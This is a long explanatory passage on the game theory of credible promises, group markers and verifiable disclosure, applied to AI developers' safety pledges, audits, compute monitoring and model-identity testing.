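Vague wording makes a broken promise hard to identify, but in this model it also keeps the sender honest. Demanding exact figures would only lead the sender to inflate them if nobody can check, though precision helps when someone can. To interpret the messages, the customer also has to know how biased the sender is, and outsiders can rarely tell how much a developer would like to overstate its case.

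### Two tests for a statement of intent

A model's safety is already determined when the developer describes it, but a pledge concerns a future action, and making the pledge can change the developer's incentives to follow through. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for pledges. A pledge is self-committing if the sender would want to keep it once the receiver believed it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true.

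Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a town with several equally good restaurants. Susan names one. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. She would have no reason to name it if she were going somewhere else, because she would then eat alone. The message passes both tests, and Farrell and Rabin expect Roberto to believe it. Two AI agents that need to agree on a file format are in the same position. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, Susan's promise to work hard fails both tests.

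The stag hunt is harder to judge. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that an agreement to play the better equilibrium can be worthless even though neither player would gain by breaking it alone. Farrell and Rabin present his example with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. Each cell lists Artemis's payoff first, then Calliope's.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts hare |
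|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis says that she will hunt stag. The message is self-committing because, if Calliope believes it, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. But if Artemis has already decided to hunt hare, she still gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and only 7 if Calliope competes with her for hares. She therefore wants Calliope to believe the promise whether or not it is true, so the message is not self-signalling. Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from it.

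Given the payoffs, Calliope's doubts are reasonable. If she thinks Artemis will hunt stag with probability *p*, she expects 9*p* from hunting stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from hunting hare, so she should hunt stag only if *p* exceeds 7/8. If she starts at one half, the promise should change her mind only if she thinks Artemis is more than seven times as likely to make it when planning to hunt stag as when planning to hunt hare.

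The stag hunt described earlier has the same feature, because a player who defects gets 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 otherwise. The promise is easier to act on there only because the receiver does better by cooperating once the probability that the partner will cooperate is just over one third.

### The reply to Aumann

Farrell and Rabin see merit in Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still do much to help the hunters coordinate on stag. One reason is that if Artemis expects Calliope to believe her promise to hunt stag, she does better by keeping it. She would lie only if she doubted that Calliope would believe her, or if she had settled on hare for some other reason, and in either case the lie could gain her at most 1. So if Calliope thinks Artemis is choosing freely, she has some reason to take the promise seriously. If she suspects that Artemis is already committed to hunting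 hare, as an agent with fixed instructions might be, Aumann's objection still applies.

*When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 2001) found that non-binding communication moved play towards the better equilibrium in simple two-player coordination games. But not every coordination game gives players Aumann's reason to lie, so this general finding does not settle whether talk helps in games that do.

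Talk may also help over time, as players learn which messages to act on. In *Efficiency versus Risk Dominance in an Evolutionary Model with Cheap Talk*, Vyrastekova (2002) modelled a population whose members imitate the most successful among them. Before each game, both players send a message with no fixed meaning. "Communicating" players always send the same message and try for the better outcome only if they receive that message back. The others send messages at random and ignore the ones they receive. The population reaches the better equilibrium if enough messages are available, but can end up in the safer, worse one if there are few.

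With her player types and Aumann's payoffs, communicators can succeed as a smaller share of the population when more messages are available. Suppose that the players who ignore messages always hunt hare. With *m* messages, such a player sends the same message as a communicator by chance in 1/*m* of their encounters, and the communicator then hunts stag alone and gets 0. In a large population, communicators do better on average than the hare hunters when they make up more than 7/(2*m* + 6) of the players. This threshold is 70% with two messages, 27% with ten and about 3% with a hundred.

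However, the model does not let a player deliberately send the communicators' message and then hunt hare, as the sender Aumann had in mind would. Such a player would get 8 from each communicator it fooled, and the communicator would get 0. That 8 is less than the 9 the player would get by cooperating, but more than it could get by hunting hare without the message. The result therefore shows that talk can emerge despite noise, which is easier than surviving deliberate imitation.

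Even sincere speakers may fail to coordinate if they disagree about the best outcome. Two developers might both want a common safety-testing standard, but each might prefer its own. If each sincerely announces its favourite, they still have no agreement on which to use. Farrell (1987) found in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* that cheap talk achieves partial coordination in games like this, but can't achieve complete coordination if there is even a small conflict. Farrell and Rabin cite a result that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least what they would get from the other's favourite outcome, because either can always accept it.

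### Repeated dealings

A promise that would not be self-committing if the parties met only once can become so if they expect to meet again. Farrell and Rabin give the example of two competing firms, one of which says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Suppose this means that both will restrict output until one cheats, and then compete as before. If the firms care enough about future profits, each does best by keeping the bargain as long as the other does.

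The offer is still not self-signalling, since a firm that plans to cheat would also like its rival to cut output for a while. It becomes self-signalling if the punishment for cheating is sufficiently worse than ordinary competition, because a firm that planned to cheat could then lose by making the offer.

The same reasoning gives a condition for keeping a pledge. Suppose that breaking it brings the sender a gain *G* now. With probability *p* someone detects the breach, and the sender then loses *L* in every later period. Let *d* be the weight the sender gives to the next period relative to the current one. The later losses are worth *L*(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), which equals *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*). The sender therefore keeps the pledge if

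*G* ≤ *p* × *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

The same condition applies to a sender that plans to keep breaking the pledge until someone notices, since it faces the same choice each period. For illustration, the gain could be 10 and the loss 2 per period.

| Chance of detection *p* | Weight on the next period *d* | Expected later loss | Does the sender keep the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 9 | No |
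| 0.7 | 0.9 | 12.6 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.3 | No |
| 1 | 0.7 | 4.7 | No |

At a weight of 0.9, better monitoring is enough to make the pledge credible, but at 0.7 even certain detection is not enough. If the weight and the chance of detection are both 0.7, the loss per period would have to rise from 2 to more than 6. The weight reflects both the sender's patience and the chance that the relationship will continue. A developer that values next year at 0.9 of this year, but sees a 22% chance that the race will be over by then, has a weight of about 0.7. A pledge that a developer has kept for years may therefore fail when the race is close to its end, even if the developer's character hasn't changed.

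A pledge backed by such a loss is still free to make, but it ties the sender's hands, so it is no longer cheap talk. The wording matters only if it makes a breach more likely to be detected or increases the loss. If customers would leave after a serious accident anyway, a promise to "take safety seriously" does neither. A promise to publish test results by a certain date might make detection more likely, because anyone can see whether the developer has missed the date.

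### Pledges among competing developers

A developer in a race also has to consider what its rivals will do. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, treat spending on safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each party sees an advantage in defecting. A developer cooperates by investing an acceptable amount in responsible development, and defects by investing less to move faster.

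Each developer compares its expected payoffs from cooperating and defecting, given how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. Askell and colleagues conclude that cooperation becomes more attractive as trust in the rival grows and as mutual cooperation brings greater benefits. Cooperation is also more attractive when a developer would lose less by cooperating alone, gain less by defecting alone, or suffer more if both defect.

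These payoffs determine whether a pledge can have any effect. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 when one exploits the other), defecting is the better choice however much a developer trusts its rival. Suppose liability law takes 3 points from a developer that neglects safety while its rival does not, reducing its payoff from 5 to 2. Cooperating is then the better choice if a developer thinks its rival is more likely than not to cooperate, and a believable pledge could persuade it of that. The pledge is also now self-committing. It still fails the other test, because a developer that intends to defect gets 2 if its rival cooperates and 1 if it does not, so it too has a reason to make the pledge.

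Askell and colleagues argue that information about a company's intentions and actions can start a virtuous circle, in which one company's visible trust in another gives the other a reason to trust it in return, but they warn that distrust can spread in the same way. They give the example of OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The condition above is hard for such a promise to meet, because the company would have to keep it when the gain from breaking it is greatest and there may be little time left to punish a breach.

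The analysis makes several simplifying assumptions, most of which Askell and colleagues state. Companies either cooperate or defect, they do so deliberately, and each understands perfectly what the other has done. Being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as interested only in profit, which they regard as a worst case. They expect repeated dealings to make cooperation easier than their one-shot game suggests, but note that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single round. They offer a way to identify which incentives matter but do not estimate any of them.

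In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) ask when a whole research community would adopt an ethics norm that nobody enforces. They simulate 100 researchers in groups of up to 20. A researcher who follows the norm gives up a share of an initial endowment. Everyone in a group risks losing a further share unless enough members follow the norm. Researchers tend to copy colleagues who are doing better.

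Cooperation spreads more easily when it costs little, when groups are small and when people believe that failure would be likely and harmful. Group size matters because one person's choice is less likely to decide the outcome in a larger group. Suppose that failure would cost each member half the endowment on average, that at least half the group must cooperate to prevent it, and that each of the other members cooperates with probability one half. In a group of two, a member's choice is decisive half the time, so cooperating is worthwhile if it costs less than 25% of the endowment. In a group of 20, it is decisive about 18% of the time, so cooperating is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 9%.

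LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend small voluntary agreements over universal ones, and single modest policies over long lists of demands. They also suggest that overstating the consequences of failure may do less harm than understating them. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with the Crawford–Sobel model, in which an audience that expects exaggeration will discount the warnings.

LaCroix and Mohseni assume, in a footnote, that anyone who says they will cooperate does so. This is their most important assumption for judging pledges, because it means their model can show when developers might accept a norm but not whether to believe the developers' signatures. They acknowledge elsewhere that cheap signals can be uninformative or dishonest. If signing and complying are separate choices, easing the agreement's terms will attract cooperators who found the old ones too demanding, but it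 won't keep out defectors who never meant to comply.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that does include liars. Two developers race for a large prize over an average of 100 rounds. Working safely costs 1 per round and gives a speed of 1, while working unsafely costs nothing and gives a speed of 1.5. An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains.

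At these speeds, if the risk of disaster is below about 33%, both developers do better if both take risks. Above about 78%, safe work prevails without any help. In between, both would do better if both worked safely, but unsafe work spreads because it wins races.

Before the race, each developer can commit to working safely, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. Some developers refuse and openly take risks. Others commit and then work unsafely, hoping to exploit a safe partner. A third group keeps its commitments, punishes any partner that breaks one by slowing it down, and works unsafely if the partner refuses to commit. Developers can also work safely without committing, or keep their commitments without punishing partners that break theirs.

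Han and colleagues found that developers that openly take risks dominate when the risk is low, and those that keep and enforce their commitments dominate in the lower part of the middle zone. At higher risks, most developers work safely without committing. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing. By contrast, punishing all unsafe work, even by developers that had promised nothing, discouraged risk-taking even where it benefited both developers.

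The commitments work in the middle zone because developers do not benefit from refusing to commit or from cheating. If a developer refuses, the committed ones stop working safely too, so it gains no speed advantage over them. If it cheats, it is penalised, which in the favourable case reduces its speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. When punishing reduces the punisher's speed by a full unit, which brings a safe developer to a halt, some cheaters survive. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheater's public reputation could be an effective penalty, and that legal contracts could enforce the agreements.

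Their claim that commitments lead to good outcomes at every level of risk depends on whose outcomes count. In the model, a disaster wipes out the reckless developer's own gains and harms nobody else. If it also harmed the public, the range in which risk-taking is desirable would shrink, and letting developers opt out would look less attractive.

The developers also detect every breach. If they detected only half, a cheater would move at an average speed of 1, as fast as an honest developer, and would save the cost of working safely.

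## Evolutionary models of group markers and their imitation

People often have to judge a stranger who has promised them nothing by a uniform, an accent or some other group marker. The partners of an AI agent that carries its developer's name are in the same position. Evolutionary models show how a marker can come to indicate cooperation, and how long it continues to do so. They don't require individuals to reason about each other. Each individual has a marker and a rule for treating others, and combinations with higher payoffs become more common because their bearers have more offspring or because others copy them. New combinations arise at random through mutation, which in these models can also mean a person trying something new.

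### Green beards

In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a conspicuous trait, lets them recognise the trait in others, and makes them help whoever has it at a cost to themselves (Gardner and West, 2010, *Greenbeards*). Richard Dawkins later pictured the trait as a green beard, which gave the idea its name.

Suppose that helping lowers the helper's fitness by *c* and raises the recipient's by *b*, and that a share *p* of the population has the beard. When two bearded individuals meet, each helps the other, so a bearded individual gains *p*(*b* − *c*) on average, while the others gain nothing. The beard therefore spreads whenever *b* exceeds *c*, even if it is rare at first and its carriers share no other genes.

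The trouble starts when someone grows the beard but doesn't help. Gardner and West call such cheats "falsebeards". If genuine greenbeards make up a share *g* of the population and falsebeards a share *f*, their average payoffs are

genuine greenbeard: *gb* − (*g* + *f*)*c*

falsebeard: *gb*.

Genuine greenbeards and falsebeards receive the same help, but only genuine greenbeards lose fitness by helping, so falsebeards do better whatever the proportions. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, genuine greenbeards do worse than even beardless individuals when fewer than a third of beards are genuine. As the greenbeards die out, falsebeards no longer have anyone to help them.

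A green beard can also lose its value without any cheats, because it no longer distinguishes anyone once everyone has it. Gruenheit, Parkinson and colleagues (2017), in *A polychromatic 'greenbeard' locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba*, point out that a successful green beard should quickly spread to the whole population.

### The secret handshake

*Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) showed how a few individuals with a private signal could move a whole population from a bad equilibrium to a better one. The first stag hunt described earlier, in which mutual cooperation yields 5, illustrates the argument. If everyone defects, everyone gets 1, and anyone who then cooperates gets 0.

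A few mutants then appear with a costless signal, the "secret handshake". They cooperate with anyone who gives the signal and defect against everyone else. They get 1 from the rest of the population and 5 from one another. If their share of the population is *x*, they get 1 + 4*x* on average while the others still get 1, so the signallers spread until everyone cooperates.

Imitators don't stop signallers from spreading. A defector who copies the handshake gets 3 from each signaller, less than the 5 that signallers get from one another. If signallers make up a share *x* of the population and imitators a share *y*, signallers earn 1 + 4*x* − *y* and imitators earn 1 + 2*x*, so imitators earn more only while they outnumber signallers by more than two to one.

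In the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 5 for cheating a cooperator, the same mutants earn 1 + 2*x* and spread at first. But an imitator earns 1 + 4*x*, which is more than a signaller earns whatever the proportion *x* of signallers, so imitators take over and everyone earns 1 again. Robson concluded that a population can reach cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma temporarily but not permanently. He was more hopeful about the repeated game, where the handshake seemed to him to make the evolution of cooperation ultimately inevitable.

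According to *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), for the argument to work, the mutants must also be able to send a message that the existing population either does not see or does not benefit from seeing. If every available message is already in use, the mutants have no private way to recognise one another.

Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied what happens after imitators take over. In their model, using the handshake can lower a player's payoff, and new mutants keep arriving. Once imitators have made one handshake useless, a new group can start cooperating with another. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) describes a further step, in which defectors who skip the handshake replace those who use it, because the handshake lowers a defector's payoff and there are no cooperators left to fool.

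Play therefore cycles between cooperation and defection. Wiseman and Yilankaya found that as mutation becomes vanishingly rare, cooperation occurs half the time on average. In the version published in 2001, they claimed only that it occurs a positive fraction of the time. In their simulations with more frequent mutation, cooperation could last for long periods. It generally did best when mutual cooperation yielded much more than mutual defection and cheating yielded only a little more, although in some cases a bigger reward for cheating led to more cooperation.

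A cost that is the same for everyone drives out cooperators before it drives out imitators, as with the charity donation discussed earlier. When nearly everyone is a signaller, cooperators give up the handshake once it costs more than 2, while imitators keep using it until it costs more than 4.

Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulated both games with the same payoffs in a population of 1,800 agents. Each agent could send any of 100 signals, whose costs ranged from 0 to 0.5 and were the same for all agents. Each agent also had a rule for which signals to answer with cooperation. In the stag hunt, cooperation became nearly universal and the population settled on a narrow range of cheap signals. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survived, but defection remained more common, and in most encounters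 one agent cooperated and the other defected.

In these simulations, a signal's popularity depended less on its cost than on how much cooperation it was currently attracting. In the prisoner's dilemma, a signal that attracted cooperation soon attracted exploitation too, and the population drifted to other signals.

### The dispute over similarity

*Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) seemed to show that markers could sustain a high level of cooperation. Each agent in the model had a tolerance and a marker, which was a number between 0 and 1. It donated to a partner if their markers differed by no more than its tolerance. Agents had no memory of earlier encounters, yet they donated 73.6% of the time.

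Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, replied that the model left out the most important defectors, agents that never donate. An agent could reduce its tolerance to zero but no further, so it still had to donate to anyone with an identical marker. Up to 97% of the population ended up in clusters with identical markers, where agents could not refuse one another. Roberts and Sherratt reran the model with one change, letting tolerance fall slightly below zero so that an agent could refuse everyone. The donation rate averaged 1.48% over 30 runs of 30,000 generations each.

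Riolo and colleagues reproduced the collapse, but attributed it to mutations that turned agents into "never donate" types too often. They reported that similarity could still lead to cooperation when this bias was weaker. The amount of cooperation depended on how often "never donate" agents appeared, the number of encounters, and the cost of donating relative to its benefit. They also tried a separate on-off trait for never donating and again found some cooperation. But their published reply gives no donation rates for either variant, so it is unclear whether cooperation recovered to near its original level.

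Both sides accepted that defectors can invade any particular group. Riolo and colleagues replied that while one group is collapsing, another with a different marker and more reliable cooperators can be growing. The overall level of cooperation then depends on how fast new groups form and how fast defectors ruin them.

### The Traulsen–Nowak condition

In *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, Traulsen and Nowak (2007) worked out when cooperators win this race. Their model has *N* individuals and *K* possible markers. Each individual has one marker and is either a cooperator or a defector, which makes 2*K* types. Individuals affect each other only if their markers match. A cooperator then gives up *c* so that its partner gains *b*, while a defector gives nothing.

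At each step, the model picks two individuals at random, with payoffs *π*₁ and *π*₂. The first adopts the second's marker and behaviour with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*β*(*π*₁ − *π*₂))).

The number *β* is the intensity of selection. At *β* = 0, individuals copy others with probability 1/2, regardless of what anyone earns. As *β* grows, they become increasingly likely to copy only those who earn more than they do.

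Individuals also occasionally change at random. Behaviour alone changes at rate *u*, such as when a cooperator starts to defect but keeps its marker. Behaviour and marker change together at rate *v*, such as when a red defector becomes a blue cooperator.

In one simulation, a population of 50 began as cooperators with a red marker. Red defectors took over after about 1,200 steps. Cooperation returned at about step 4,500 under a blue marker, and blue defectors ended it at about step 6,000. Cooperation took so long to return because a single blue cooperator has nobody to cooperate with. It gains nothing, like the red defectors around it, so only luck can produce a second one. Once there are several, they help one another and spread.

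Traulsen and Nowak briefly justify their main result by comparing the payoffs in the two kinds of contest between cooperators and defectors.

| Encounter | Payoff to the first player, same marker | Payoff to the first player, different markers |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator meets cooperator | *b* − *c* | *b* − *c* |
| Cooperator meets defector | −*c* | 0 |
| Defector meets cooperator | *b* | 0 |
| Defector meets defector | 0 | 0 |

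When selection is weak and the population large, the behaviour whose two payoffs have the larger sum has the advantage. If the markers are the same, cooperators total *b* − 2*c* and defectors *b*, so cooperators are behind by 2*c*. If the markers differ, cooperators total *b* − *c* and defectors 0, so cooperators are ahead by *b* − *c*. Same-marker contests arise at rate *u* and different-marker contests at rate *v*. Cooperators are therefore more common than defectors, averaged over time, if *v*(*b* − *c*) > 2*uc*, or

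*b*/*c* > 1 + 2*u*/*v*.

The ratio *u*/*v* depends on how individuals acquire markers and behaviour. In what Traulsen and Nowak call the cultural model, people learn both from others and are equally likely to switch to any other type, at a rate *μ* for each. Only one type has the same marker and the opposite behaviour, so *u* = *μ*. There are *K* − 1 types with a different marker and the opposite behaviour, so *v* = (*K* − 1)*μ*. The condition becomes

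*b*/*c* > (*K* + 1)/(*K* − 1).

| Number of markers *K* | Benefit-to-cost ratio *b*/*c* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 1.02 |

If the recipient of help gains twice what the helper gives up, defectors are more common than cooperators when there are two markers, but less common when there are five. With very many markers, cooperators are more common even if the recipient gains only slightly more than the helper gives up.

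The condition is much harder to meet if one gene controls the marker and another controls behaviour, because a defector then needs two rare mutations at once to become a cooperator with a new marker. If the marker consists of ten binary digits, behaviour is an eleventh, and each digit mutates with probability 0.001, then *b*/*c* must exceed about 200 according to Traulsen and Nowak's formulas for *u* and *v*.

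These thresholds hold for rare mutation, weak selection, and rates of change that are equal in both directions. In simulations with more frequent mutation, cooperation needed a higher benefit-to-cost ratio. Frequent mutation maintains defectors with every marker, so new cooperators have no marker that is free from exploitation. Very large populations have the same problem, because rare types take a long time to die out.

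The cultural model also assumes that starting to defect while keeping a familiar marker is no easier than any other change. If switching behaviour while keeping the marker were five times as likely as switching to any one of the other types, the threshold for ten markers would rise from 1.22 to about 2.1. This second assumption seems closer to the truth for AI agents, since an operator can change an agent's instructions without changing its label.

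Even when the condition holds, the outcome is favourable only on average over many cycles. Each marker works until defectors adopt it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that this kind of cooperation is not an equilibrium, and lasts only because markers and behaviour keep changing. A receiver who meets a stranger with a blue marker needs to know whether defectors have adopted that marker yet, and can't learn this from the long-run average. The marker's past record is also a poor guide, because it looks best just before defectors adopt the marker.

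### What can keep a marker honest

A marker can last longer if the same thing produces both the marker and the behaviour. Traulsen and Nowak model this with a gene in which *n* digits determine behaviour and *L* of those digits also affect the marker. The condition is then *b*/*c* > (2*n* − *L*)/*L*. With *n* = 10, the benefit must exceed 19 times the cost if one digit overlaps, three times the cost if five do, and the cost alone if all ten do. With full overlap, a cooperator cannot become a defector without changing its marker.

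Gruenheit and colleagues found something close to this in *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba. When food runs out, thousands of its cells gather into a fruiting body, in which some cells die to form a stalk while others survive as spores. The cells use proteins on their surfaces both to identify partners and to stick to them. The researchers mixed pairs of strains from the same area of North Carolina, and the strains separated significantly in 167 of 207 mixtures. Strains separated more when the genes for these proteins differed more (a correlation of 0.49), but separation was barely correlated with overall genetic distance (0.09). Among four strains tested in the laboratory, how strongly the proteins bound to each other also predicted how much the strains separated.

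The gene pair has so many variants that nearly every strain has its own, which helps keep it from becoming a single green-beard marker that every strain carries. But sticking together only determines who joins the group, and does not by itself make each strain contribute its share of the stalk.

Such tight links between a marker and cooperation are rare outside microbes. Gardner and West doubt that green beards explain much human cooperation, because falsebeards, which display the marker without cooperating, can often undermine them. The link between an AI agent's label and its conduct is even looser, because its developer can quickly retrain it under the same name.

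A marker that is only loosely linked to behaviour can survive imitation if individuals mostly meet and copy their neighbours, because a successful imitator is soon surrounded by other imitators. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an imitator that meets other imitators in a share *r* of its encounters, and cooperators in the rest, earns an average of 5(1 − *r*) + *r* = 5 − 4*r*. When *r* exceeds one half, this is less than the 3 that a cooperator earns among cooperators.

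Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose substantially when Abolhasani and colleagues placed their agents on a 40 × 40 grid and let them interact and reproduce only locally. *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (2011) reports that markers commonly increase cooperation in models with spatial structure, and that a greater variety of markers increases it further. Clustering may support cooperation without any markers, so the whole increase can't be attributed to them. Clustering also doesn't protect agents that meet random strangers in an open marketplace.

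Markers that take a long time to acquire are a third possibility. In their reply to Roberts and Sherratt, Riolo and colleagues suggested that defectors would invade quickly where markers are easy to copy, but that a language or accent might be hard to copy. Someone who wants to cheat a community for a month is unlikely to spend years learning to sound like its members. This protection is weaker in writing than in person, because a language model can now adopt a group's turns of phrase within seconds.

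An accent also doesn't stop a native speaker from cheating. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, the defectors who ruin a marker may be former cooperators who already have it. Markers that are hard to learn also make it harder for cooperators to switch to a new one. If this difficulty halved *v* and left *u* unchanged, the threshold for ten markers would rise from 1.22 to 1.44, so cooperators would need a larger benefit from cooperation than with markers anyone could copy.

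## Theory of verifiable claims: disclosure and inspectable programs

A verifiable claim is one whose truth the receiver, or someone the receiver trusts, can check. Defectors can eventually copy most markers, but they can't prove a false claim. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, observed that many economic studies assume managers' announcements are credible only when costly signals accompany them. But managers who can prove what they announce don't need such a signal, just as someone selling a diamond can prove its weight by letting the buyer weigh it.

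### Unravelling

Suppose a box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many and cannot lie, but can be vague or say nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argues that a buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, if the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty.

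Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal data about his product but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst that the report allows, so the salesman does best by revealing everything relevant.

AI developers with safety-test scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 would be in the same position. If none of them published their scores, customers would assume each had a score of 50, and every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. The silent developers would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and so on until only a developer with a score of 0 had no reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling. Even a careless developer with a score of 30 would publish it to keep customers from assuming a lower one, so the process doesn't rely on good character.

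Like games with cheap talk, Milgrom's game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every report. Milgrom dismisses this equilibrium as unreasonable, because a buyer who has seen proof would do better by acting on it.

### Reasons for silence

Unravelling requires that disclosure is free and that the receiver knows the sender has the information. *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture slides on corporate disclosure, describes what happens when either condition fails.

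Suppose disclosure costs *c*, perhaps because a test report reveals useful methods to competitors. A sender of quality *x* gets *x* − *c* by disclosing, and by staying silent gets the average quality of all silent senders. The sender at the threshold does equally well either way, so

*x* − *c* = average quality of senders at or below *x*.

If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, senders below a threshold *x* have an average quality of *x*/2, so the threshold for disclosing at a cost *c* is 2*c*. At a cost of 10, senders below 20 stay silent and receivers value them at 10. A sender of quality 15 would get only 5 by disclosing, compared with 10 by staying silent. At a cost of 25, half of all senders stay silent, and at 50 or more nobody discloses.

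In Spence's model, education is informative because it is costly. When claims can be verified, cost only keeps information from being disclosed, so a cheaper audit is better as long as it is just as hard to fool.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. In the version of his answer that Jiang presents, a manager has no information with probability *p*, and investors can't tell a manager who has nothing to report from one who is hiding bad news. If *μ* is the average quality and *F*(*x*) is the share of senders with quality below *x*, informed senders disclose only above the threshold *y* that solves

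*p*(*μ* − *y*) = (1 − *p*) × ∫*F*(*x*)d*x*,

where the integral runs from the lowest quality to *y*. With quality again spread evenly from 0 to 100, the threshold depends on *p* as follows.

| Chance that the sender has no evidence | Informed senders stay silent below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 24 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 49 |

If half of all developers never run a certain safety test, a developer that ran it and scored 35 can stay silent, and customers won't be able to tell it apart from those that never ran the test. Requiring every developer to run the test would make silence less effective, even if nobody had to publish the result, because customers would know that a silent developer had a score. The rule would need some proof that each developer had run the test.

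Silence is also harder to interpret when the sender doesn't know what its audience wants, a case that *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses. A report that a model refuses almost every risky question might please a regulator but put off a customer who expects the model to refuse harmless questions too.

Finally, the receiver may be unable to tell whether a report is complete. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." When the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the salesman presents the most favourable ones. Suppose a safe model passes 95% of a large set of tests and an unsafe one passes 50%. Either developer can select ten passed tests to publish, so those passes have a likelihood ratio of 1 and don't help a customer tell the models apart. If the customer picks ten tests at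 random, the safe model passes them all about 60% of the time and the unsafe one about 0.1% of the time, a ratio of roughly 600. Ten passes look the same in both cases, so a reader of a safety report needs to know who chose the tests.

Some claims are too vague or too expensive to check. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Instead of making such a claim, a seller can sometimes guarantee an outcome that buyers can observe. Buyers can't easily inspect how well a car was built, but they can see whether it breaks down. A seller who offers less than a full warranty therefore gives them reason to suspect that the car is badly built. An AI developer could promise to compensate customers for specified failures. However, Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the car's quality, whereas customers can also cause an AI system to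 fail by misusing it. The promise is also worth little for a disaster whose damages would exceed what the developer could pay.

### What developers can prove

Brundage, Avin and colleagues applied the idea of verifiable claims to AI companies in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They wanted developers to make claims specific enough for others to test against evidence, and looked for mechanisms to supply that evidence. Some of these are institutional, such as outside audits, red teams that try to make a system misbehave, rewards for finding faults, and shared records of incidents. Others rely on software, such as logs of how a system was built and used, or on hardware, such as secure chips and precise measurement of computing power.

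How much an audit can prove depends on the auditors' access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish auditors who can only send a model questions from those who can also examine its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Auditors with the weights can trace how the model produces an answer, or retrain it to see whether it has a hidden dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, training data and the developer's own test results, which would make selective reporting harder. Placing evaluators inside the company and requiring audits by law could help provide this access.

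Checking a promise not to train a model above a certain size requires evidence about computing power. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that specialised chips occasionally store a copy of the weights they are training. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check that the stored copies matched a declared run. Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips rather than all of them. If 1% of the chips had taken part in a forbidden run and kept traces of it, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Sampling works only if the inspectors know where all the chips are, so Shavit also proposed tracking chip sales.

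Customers may also want to know whether the model they are using is the one the auditors examined. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers from commercial services with answers from the original weights of Meta's Llama models and found statistically detectable differences in 11 of 31 cases. A provider may have compressed the model to save money, so such a difference does not show bad faith. A cryptographic proof can show that a particular answer came from particular weights without revealing the weights, but producing such proofs for very large models is expensive.

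| Mechanism | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | How the model and the company performed on the points examined | That there are no faults elsewhere, or that nothing has changed since |
| Red team or reward for finding faults | That a particular fault exists | That no other fault exists |
| Tamper-resistant log | What the logged systems did | What happened on other systems |
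| Monitoring of computing power | Whether known chips took part in an undeclared run | That there are no secret chips, or that a declared run is harmless |
| Statistical test of model identity | That two models answer differently | That they would behave alike on every question |
| Cryptographic proof of an answer's source | That certain weights produced the answer | That the weights are safe |

These mechanisms all concern present or past facts, so none can prove that a developer will keep a pledge next year. They support a pledge mainly by making a breach easier to detect, and the developer still needs to lose something if a breach is detected.

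### Programs that read each other

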